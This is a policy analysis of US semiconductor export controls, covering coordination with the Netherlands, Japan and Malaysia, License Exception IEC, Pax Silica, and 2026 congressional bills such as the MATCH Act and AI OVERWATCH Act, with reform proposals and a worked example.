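The two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, show how the United States could push an ally without forbidding anything outright. BIS removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US parts, but only for these models and only while the exporting country didn't control them itself. Once the Netherlands listed them, ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses. The Dutch government gave security reasons for its decision, which also restored its control over a Dutch company's exports.

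### What parliaments and the public learned

In January 2023 officials would barely confirm that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reached an understanding. The Dutch parliament got its first official outline on 8 March, in a letter from the trade minister that named neither China nor ASML. The Japanese public could read a draft rule at the end of that month. Both parliaments and the public could examine the national rules, but they couldn't check whether they matched what the governments had promised each other, or whether the United States had promised anything in return.

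Dutch ministers still keep such talks confidential. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked what the Netherlands was seeking in its contacts with the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the European Commission. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), replied on 12 May that the government was in constant contact with other technology-producing countries but couldn't discuss the content because of "diplomatic confidentiality". He gave essentially the same reply to other questions in June.

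Secrecy may help governments compromise, but it also makes it harder for parliaments to hold them to account, because a minister can describe a rule as a purely national decision even if it was part of a deal.

### Gaps in the equipment controls

The three countries' controls still differ in which machines they cover and which Chinese factories can buy them. Chinese companies can buy older immersion machines for less advanced production, but some of those machines can help make more advanced chips if engineers expose the same layer several times. The US government has identified gaps in the controls on sub-systems that go into chipmaking tools. Closing those gaps is part of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Miller & Chevalier.

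Servicing is a separate problem because a lithography machine needs spare parts, software and visits from engineers for years after the sale. A factory that bought its machines before the controls can keep running if the supplier keeps servicing them. Controls on exports of goods may block spare parts without stopping engineers' visits. Wolf told the commission that allied laws were largely limited to the aims of the existing regimes, and that allies needed wider powers to control services, end uses and end users. BIS had narrowed its own restriction on Americans in October 2023 by exempting those working for companies based in many allied countries.

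The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is intended to close these gaps. As Sjoerdsma described it in May, the bill required the US government to seek country-wide controls with a presumption of denial for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern. Companies could also need licenses to service machines they had already sold. Under the version described in Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions. If they hadn't, Commerce would have to apply US controls to the allies' equipment.

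The Dutch government said it shared the general security concern but objected to the method. Sjoerdsma, who described the Dutch approach as "surgical", said EU law requires country-neutral controls and a separate judgment on each application. A presumption of denial for a whole country is hard to reconcile with those requirements. The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 percent in 2026, according to the question Sjoerdsma answered in May.

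In July 2026, lawmakers moved the MATCH Act and two other chip measures into the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Dutch objections then sharpened. Dutch minister Sjoerdsma had already raised them with Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November he told parliament that the Netherlands would "not have its policies dictated to it" and that his main priority was to get the act out of the defense bill.

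He had not succeeded by the time the text came out. On the morning of 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the measure too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released a defense bill that included the measure. Sjoerdsma was due to start two days of talks in Washington on 9 December.

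*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former National Security Council official who says the released version is softer than the original. The released version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China. The House had not yet voted, so the national controls of 2023 to 2025 still applied at that point.

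China could make it risky for companies such as ASML to comply with foreign export controls. In a second set of answers on 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own territory. China has announced a list of foreign organizations and people who help carry out such laws. A Dutch company could face American penalties for servicing a machine and Chinese penalties for refusing. Sjoerdsma said European law had ways to soften the effects of foreign rules but wouldn't say whether the government might use them.

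### License Exception IEC

BIS took a less confrontational approach in September 2024 with an interim final rule on quantum computers, chipmaking tools, advanced transistors and metal 3D printing. Several allies had already adopted similar controls. BIS required a license for every destination but created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) for countries with equivalent rules.

BIS numbered most of the new entries with a 9 after the letter, as in 3A901, which separates them from entries agreed in a multilateral regime. Under a license exception in *15 C.F.R. § 740.24*, an exporter can ship without a license if a BIS table lists the buyer's country beside the entry. The exception also covers reexports between eligible countries and transfers within them.

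A country can qualify for one item and not for another. These examples come from BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, dated 2 December 2024, which appears to be the latest version.

| Item | Eligible foreign countries |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers (4A906) | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, United Kingdom |
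| Technology for gate-all-around transistors (3E905) | The same countries except New Zealand |
| Cryogenic cooling systems (3A904) | Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Metal 3D printers (2B910) | Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |

Under this table, an American company can send a controlled quantum computer to Japan without a license. The exception doesn't cover sending Japan the cooling system that keeps such a computer near absolute zero, but it does cover sending one to Germany. Only Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom qualify for every item. South Korea, one of the world's largest chip producers, isn't in the table.

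BIS's table of eligible countries may not reflect current law in Europe. The EU's common list has covered quantum computers in all 27 member states since November 2025, but only eight of them are eligible for that item. Sweden and Poland, for example, may have the equivalent control, but exporters can't use the exception for shipments there until BIS adds those countries to the table.

BIS keeps the License Exception IEC table on its website and updates the table's date in the EAR by a separate rule. In 2024 it posted new eligibility for Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September and published *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) in the Federal Register on 16 October. During that month, a company that read only the Federal Register could have applied for licenses it didn't need.

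The exception probably didn't cause most of these controls. Eight foreign countries already qualified for at least one item when the rule came out in September, so they had adopted controls before it, though US officials may have told them about the exception privately beforehand. Six more qualified by December, and some of those governments had probably also started work on their controls before September.

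### Pressure and exemptions

The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a way to act when an ally won't. In December 2024 BIS used it to cover many foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China, even if the manufacturer had no American factory. It exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. BIS published the rule on 5 December, asked for comments afterwards, and extended the comment period in January (BIS, 2025).

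Exemptions make this pressure more acceptable because a government can keep control of its own companies by adopting similar rules. Since March 2022, BIS has also kept a list of countries that committed to substantially similar controls on Russia and Belarus, and it excludes them from certain US requirements. Some countries are fully excluded, and others only for particular items. This was easier to arrange than a control on chip tools for China because most of the countries on the list had already decided to punish Russia for invading Ukraine.

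The November 2026 rule on data centers contains a broader threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Penalties on countries include import restrictions and a lower export control status. The bureau may also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary includes no test for when a country has tolerated evasion. This gives Commerce room to bargain, but a government that wants to avoid punishment can't be sure how much enforcement is enough.

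BIS has also rewarded the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which isn't a traditional export control partner. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies, and made some exports to the UAE government and approved companies eligible for a license exception (BIS, 2026). BIS cited the UAE's commitment to effective export controls and its military and commercial partnership with the United States. BIS kept license requirements for advanced chips, with some exceptions.

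Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* describes the new status as odd because the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes. The decision suggests that a country can earn better treatment without joining a regime, but also that other interests can count as much as its export controls. Other governments therefore can't easily tell what they would have to do to get the same status.

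### Malaysia's permit rule and trade agreement

In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for traders moving high-performance American AI chips through the country. Malaysian officials had said in May that the Trump administration was pressing them for stronger controls. A former BIS adviser speculated that the United States might exempt Malaysia from its next chip rule in return, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs*.

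On 26 October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that commits it to cooperate in controlling exports of sensitive technology. Malaysia must also keep its companies from undermining US controls, for example by selling products that American companies may not sell. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day. To put the commitment into practice, Malaysia would still need its own rules specifying which chips require an export permit, and officials to enforce them. Malaysia and the United States also had to complete their domestic procedures before their agreement could take effect.

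The permit rule came three months before the signing, so it can't have resulted from the signed agreement, though it may have helped Malaysia in the negotiations. Four days after the signing, Republican Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Malaysian officials had begun to crack down on chip diversion, but he still called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point". He asked Commerce to share information and help Malaysia check who owned its new data centers.

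Malaysia didn't get the exemption, and BIS included it among the five countries that need licenses under the November 2026 rule. BIS may have had evidence that chips were still being diverted through Malaysia despite the permit rule. But other governments could reasonably conclude that adopting a control and signing an agreement won't protect them from new US restrictions.

### What Pax Silica requires

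The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). By August 2026 there were 25, including the EU, for which the Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). A separate AI Opportunity Statement, on expanding access to AI, had 35 signatories.

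The Pax Silica declaration doesn't mention export controls by name. In the text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "understand the importance of coordinating the enforcement" of their policies to protect sensitive technologies, and they intend to cooperate on investment security. They don't promise to control any item, refuse any license or share information about buyers, and they set no deadlines. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the document a non-binding declaration of intent with no new semiconductor policies.

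Pax Silica could still help governments agree on controls later, because officials who work together on minerals or factories may find it easier to discuss exports. So far membership has given countries little protection from US controls. Singapore was among the first to sign, and less than a year later BIS required licenses for advanced chips going there.

### The complaint about late notice

Allied governments often object that the United States consults them after it has already decided what to do. The October 2022 rule took effect before Japan or the Netherlands had agreed to follow. When BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it left 17 of the EU's 27 members out of the group of 18 favored allies, and the European Commission publicly expressed concern the same day. In November 2026, after the data-center rule was published, Singapore was still reviewing the details.

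EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said of the MATCH Act that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, not impose them on each other. The Dutch government knew about the bill for months and could lobby against it, so its complaint is more about who decides than about lack of notice. Allies have less opportunity to object to a BIS rule because the text usually stays secret until BIS is ready to publish it.

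US officials have reason to keep draft rules to themselves, because every government that sees a draft increases the risk of a leak. Chinese companies stocked up on chipmaking tools and memory when they expected new controls. But allies can't prepare a matching rule without knowing what it should match. If the United States acts first and the allies need nine months or more to follow, as they did in 2023, Chinese buyers still get advance warning of the allied controls. BIS could show a few allied officials the technical parameters without giving them the date.

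This kind of consultation has probably become more difficult since March 2025, when Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's contacts with foreign governments. That same month, the head of BIS was promising to push allies harder to adopt US-style controls.

### Incentives, pressure and shared intelligence

Pressure has the clearest record of changing what an ally controls. The Netherlands took over licensing of the two older ASML models eleven months after the United States claimed jurisdiction over them, and Malaysia adopted its permit rule two months after reporting American pressure. Both governments may also have had their own reasons. Repeated pressure seems to become less effective, though. The Dutch government accepted controls in 2023 and 2024, but by November 2026 it was calling the reach of the MATCH Act unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to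 curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Incentives have caused less conflict. License Exception IEC gave 14 countries easier access to at least some American technology without requiring them to accept US jurisdiction over their exports. But the benefit is small for a country that buys little of this technology from the United States, and avoiding a license application won't compensate a toolmaker for losing its sales to China. The exception works best at keeping countries aligned when their policies are already similar.

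Shared intelligence is the hardest to judge because governments rarely reveal what they exchange. It matters most when a control is expensive, because an ally has to believe that the technology threatens its own security. The January 2023 understanding may have depended on such exchanges, but no published evidence shows how much. Commerce agents and the Singapore police cooperated more visibly when they jointly inspected Megaspeed's sites. Cotton's request that Commerce share more with Malaysia suggests that US officials hadn't always offered this kind of help, even when they wanted the other government to do more.

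## Proposals to change who decides and what is published

Congress may soon take some decisions about chip exports away from BIS. The annual defense bill, whose final text came out on 8 December 2026, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and let Congress review licenses for other advanced chips. Other reformers want BIS to publish more, the other departments to have more say over licenses, or BIS to move out of Commerce. Another group wants a new regime, without Russia, in which allies would agree on controls.

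### Open nominations

Outsiders can't find out which technologies the government considered controlling and then left alone. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a remedy in *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), the policy program better known as Project 2025. Thomas Gilman, a Commerce official in the first Trump administration, wrote the chapter on the department. His process has four steps:

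1. Any company, private organization or part of the government can nominate an emerging or foundational technology at any time.
2. Every quarter, BIS publishes the nominations and invites comments, but keeps the nominators' names confidential.
3. BIS announces whether it will control each technology and why. If it will, it also gives the classification number and explains how strict the control is.
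4. People who disagree can challenge the decision, confidentially if necessary.

The third step would change the most. Under it, for example, BIS would have had to explain why it never controlled brain-computer interfaces. Defense could also nominate a technology and get a public answer, which it can't count on when it proposes a technology in a closed committee.

Gilman complained that BIS had controlled only slightly more than 40 emerging and foundational technologies since 2018. His count probably includes many items that came from the multilateral regimes, because BIS has rarely used Section 1758.

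A quarterly list of candidates would also show Chinese buyers what to stockpile. BIS could avoid this by publishing nominations only after it had decided on them, but then nobody could correct a mistake before the decision. If nominators' names were confidential, a toolmaker could nominate a rival's product without readers knowing that it had a commercial motive. BIS's small rulemaking staff would also have to write reasons for every nomination, including the bad ones. The second Trump administration doesn't appear to have adopted the process.

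### License statistics and proposed rules

Gilman also wanted BIS to send congressional committees customs data every quarter, listing each shipment's exporter, product, buyer and destination, and the outcome of any license application. This would show what companies shipped, which the approvals that House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast released in November 2026 did not. The public would not receive the data.

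Britain's quarterly licensing figures are a model for publication, but BIS would find it hard to publish similar figures for the most advanced chips because so few companies make them. If BIS published a total for chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, each company could subtract its own licenses to work out its rival's. To reduce this risk, BIS could delay the figures or leave out dollar values.

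Figures on disputes between departments would reveal much less about companies. BIS could publish how often each department objected to a license and how often it was overruled. This would largely settle the argument over whether Commerce routinely overrides Defense. Officials might object to fewer licenses if they knew their objections were being counted, but that seems a minor drawback.

Congress could also restore the preference for proposed rules that it dropped in 2018, with an exception for emergencies. But BIS would have good reason to call almost every rule on China an emergency, and without court review nobody could make it defend that choice. A more objective test would limit the exception to products that buyers can stockpile. BIS would then take comments before issuing a control like the 2015 one on security research, but not before issuing one on memory chips.

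### Votes and vetoes

The chair of the Operating Committee now usually settles license disputes alone. The 2023 House review proposed that the committee decide them by majority vote instead, especially on exports to China. McClafferty and Mince expected this change to make it harder for companies to get a license when departments disagree.

How much harder would depend on the rule for ties. Suppose Commerce and State want to approve the sale of a chipmaking tool, and Defense and Energy want to refuse it:

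- If a license needs a majority, BIS refuses it.
- If a refusal needs a majority, BIS grants the license.
- If ties go to more senior officials, the company waits.

Gilman preferred to give each department an equal vote and send unresolved disputes to the national security adviser and the four secretaries for a final decision. Five people can't tie if they all vote, but they have little time to consider individual machines. If a quarter of the committee's roughly 380 cases a year ended in ties, they would get nearly two a week.

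A less prominent recommendation in the review would require BIS to refer certain licensing and classification decisions to the other departments. This might matter more than a new voting rule, which wouldn't require those referrals on its own.

A Defense veto over licenses would go further than a majority vote. Defense already has a veto over temporary 0Y521 listings and, at first, over removals from the Entity List. A wider veto would prevent commercial arguments from outweighing a serious military one. But Defense would bear none of the cost of a lost sale, so it would have little reason to approve a doubtful case.

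Giving State or Defense a veto over draft rules could allow exports that a new control would have stopped, whereas a veto over licenses stops exports. State, for instance, could block a chip control to avoid upsetting an ally.

### Moving BIS or merging it with other agencies

The Commerce Department promotes American exports and also decides which ones to forbid. Critics see a conflict of interest, and moving Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to the Defense or State Department would remove it. But Defense would bring its own bias, and it knows less than Commerce about what foreign competitors sell. The president can also take a rule away from Commerce without moving BIS, as he seems to have done with the November 2026 data-center rule.

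The Obama administration tried to create a single licensing agency. Obama ordered a review of export controls in 2009, and in April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced four goals: one control list, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. At the time, exporters had to work out whether a part belonged on the State Department's weapons list or the Commerce Department's dual-use list, and the two departments sometimes disagreed. The new agency would have been independent, with a board of cabinet secretaries.

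Acting without Congress, the administration set up a center to coordinate enforcement and, from 2013, moved many less sensitive military parts from State's list to Commerce's. The proposed single agency and single list needed legislation, which Congress never passed. Twelve years after the first transfers, GAO still found license information spread across several computer systems. Gilman thought the reforms had made it easier for adversaries to get American technology and wanted to reverse them.

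The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, revived the idea in November 2025, when it recommended combining BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and the export control offices at State and Defense. One agency could keep all the information about a Chinese buyer in one place, which would fix much of what GAO criticized. A merger wouldn't end policy disagreements, because a board of cabinet secretaries could split over a chip license just as their departments do now. Carrying out the merger could also slow licensing for a year or more.

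### The bills in Congress

Four bills would change how the government controls chips or the tools to make them. The defense bill includes three of these bills and some of the aims of the fourth.

| Bill | Main effect | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans the most powerful chips for China; gives Congress 30 days to review licenses for others | In the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track exported chips | In the defense bill |
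| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking tools | In the defense bill, in a softer form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce control the use of chips over a network | Passed by the House in January; the defense bill has its own provision on remote access |

A Senate committee approved one version of the defense bill in June, and the House passed another on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the negotiated text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed, approved them on 3 December.

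#### AI OVERWATCH Act

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) set out the act's mechanism in detail in June, though negotiators have since changed at least some of it. It divided data-center chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every license for "restricted" chips going to China, Russia and several other countries. BIS could approve a license for "covered" chips after notifying Congress.

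A chip would be restricted if its TPP reached 21,000, the limit BIS set for easier review in January 2026. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would be covered but not restricted. But a chip first sold after 1 January 2026 would be restricted at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 in China but not a new chip with a third of its computing power. The amendment also set limits on memory and connection speeds, which BIS had applied to Nvidia's H20 only by letter.

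BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and proposed license for covered chips at least 30 days before approving the license, or 60 days in summer, when Congress is often away. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the buyer didn't support China's military and that American customers wouldn't face shortages. Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution, which could name only the buyer and the type and number of chips.

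FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, compares this to the review that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The design is weak because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

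The notices would still matter because committee members would see a license in time to object publicly or put pressure on BIS. Under current law they can ask for the information, but they may not know there is anything to ask for.

The amendment would also have canceled existing licenses for covered chips. BIS would then have had to refuse new applications within one business day. This requirement would have ended two weeks after Commerce gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race against China. The December bill would ban Blackwell chips for 18 months, according to a former official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the act as writing President Trump's own restrictions into law. If so, its main effect would be to stop him from relaxing them in a trade deal.

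#### Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this bill 42 to 0, according to Legis1. As introduced in May 2025, it gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The negotiated version would let Commerce choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

Engineers have proposed checking a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away. This check could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia hadn't gone to Beijing, as long as nobody had copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

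Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang strengthened the case for the bill at the Senate hearing on 3 December, when he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The main objection is that foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its location. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, partly because American lawmakers had called for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, but it has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track processors for US government audits.

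#### Remote Access Security Act

This bill would add remote access to the activities ECRA covers, so BIS could require a license for renting out a chip even if the chip never moved. BIS worked around its lack of this power in its November 2026 rule, but explicit authority would make the rule more likely to survive if a company challenged it in court.

If Congress put cloud computing under ECRA without changing the law's exemption from the APA, BIS could regulate a large part of the internet economy with fewer checks than almost any other agency faces. The defense bill would give BIS this power and also direct Commerce to impose a license requirement for remote access.

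#### MATCH Act

AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, less than three weeks after its introduction. After 150 days, the bill would impose US controls on all of uncooperative allies' chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Negotiators have since softened the rules on servicing. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but the bill would now let them do so with US permission.

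The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that a deadline in law makes the threat credible. An ally can hope that BIS will back down, but BIS can't waive a statute. The bill's critics worry about this same rigidity. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes controls in statute as "almost immutable", and chipmaking changes faster than Congress usually acts. Even BIS, which can change its own rules without Congress, took a year to restrict Nvidia's A800.

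The bill's aims could also make it harder to persuade allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the bill's supporters want to remove a competitive disadvantage for American toolmakers as well as slow China down.

#### Passing controls in a defense bill

Attaching the measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year, gives them a much better chance of becoming law. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the NDAA, and it didn't become law. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to leave chip controls out again to avoid harming the industry.

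Another objection is that negotiators settled the final wording in private, although the three bills had been public for months and had gone through committees. The text runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote on it within days of its release. Congress has not been much more open here than BIS was with its data-center rule.

### A new regime with allies

Wolf wants the United States and its allies to set up a standing export control regime without Russia. It would cover four things:

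- military and weapons-related items that Russia can block in the existing regimes
- technologies that matter strategically, especially for China and Russia, but fall outside those regimes' mandates
- products used for human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance equipment
- unlisted products and services that help particular buyers or uses.

The members could start as an informal group within Wassenaar. Wolf also proposed a senior envoy with a full-time staff to work with allied governments, and common standards for the legal powers and resources that each country needs. The standards matter because a government can agree to a control and then find that its law doesn't allow it to impose that control. To encourage countries to join, the United States would offer lower trade barriers and better access to its market.

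Wolf's best evidence is the Australia Group, which works without Russia or China. Its members have agreed on controls for newer technologies such as peptide synthesizers, machines that build short chains of amino acids. But those controls address chemical and biological weapons, which nearly every government fears. Controls on commercial chips would cost some members far more than others, and the Dutch government still insists on judging each export separately. If the new regime worked by consensus, the Netherlands could block proposals, as Russia can now.

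Wolf acknowledged that allies were skeptical, partly, he said, because they suspected Washington wanted to help its own companies. He also wanted a Commerce office to study whether controls work and report to Congress, because BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of them properly. Such reports could help persuade allies if the office were honest about the controls' failures.

### One chip control under two designs

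Suppose BIS learns that Chinese companies are training AI models on chips with memory speeds of 1,300 gigabytes per second, just under the 1,400 limit in Mast's June amendment, and wants to lower the limit to 1,000. The table compares Gilman's open nominations with the amendment's procedure for changing limits.

The example takes its quarterly schedule from Gilman and its 30-day wait from the amendment. Its other dates assume a 60-day comment period, a month for BIS to decide afterwards and two months for the departments to agree. The example also assumes that two years have passed since Commerce delivered its AI strategy, because the amendment would have frozen its limits until then.

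| | Open nominations | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Someone nominates the chips | BIS proposes the new limit to the other departments |
| First people outside the executive branch to see it | The public, on 31 March | Two congressional committees, on 10 March |
| Public comment | Until 30 May | Not required |
| Who can block it | BIS, if it publishes its reasons | Any two of the four departments |
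| Earliest effective date | 30 June | 9 April |
| Public warning | 91 days | None, unless someone leaks it |

Chinese buyers would have about three times as long to stock up under Gilman's design as they had before the December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory. Under the amendment, they would have advance warning only if Congress or one of the departments leaked the plan, and the control would start almost twelve weeks sooner.

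Suppose the new limit accidentally covers a chip that hospitals use in servers for medical scans. If nominations were open, the manufacturer could point this out in April, before the control took effect, but under the amendment it might find out on 9 April that it needed a license for every Chinese hospital. Raising the limit again to fix the mistake would take another majority vote, an updated strategy and another 30 days. The hospitals would probably have to wait, but BIS could shorten the delay by approving the licenses quickly, whereas it couldn't recall chips that Chinese AI companies had already bought.
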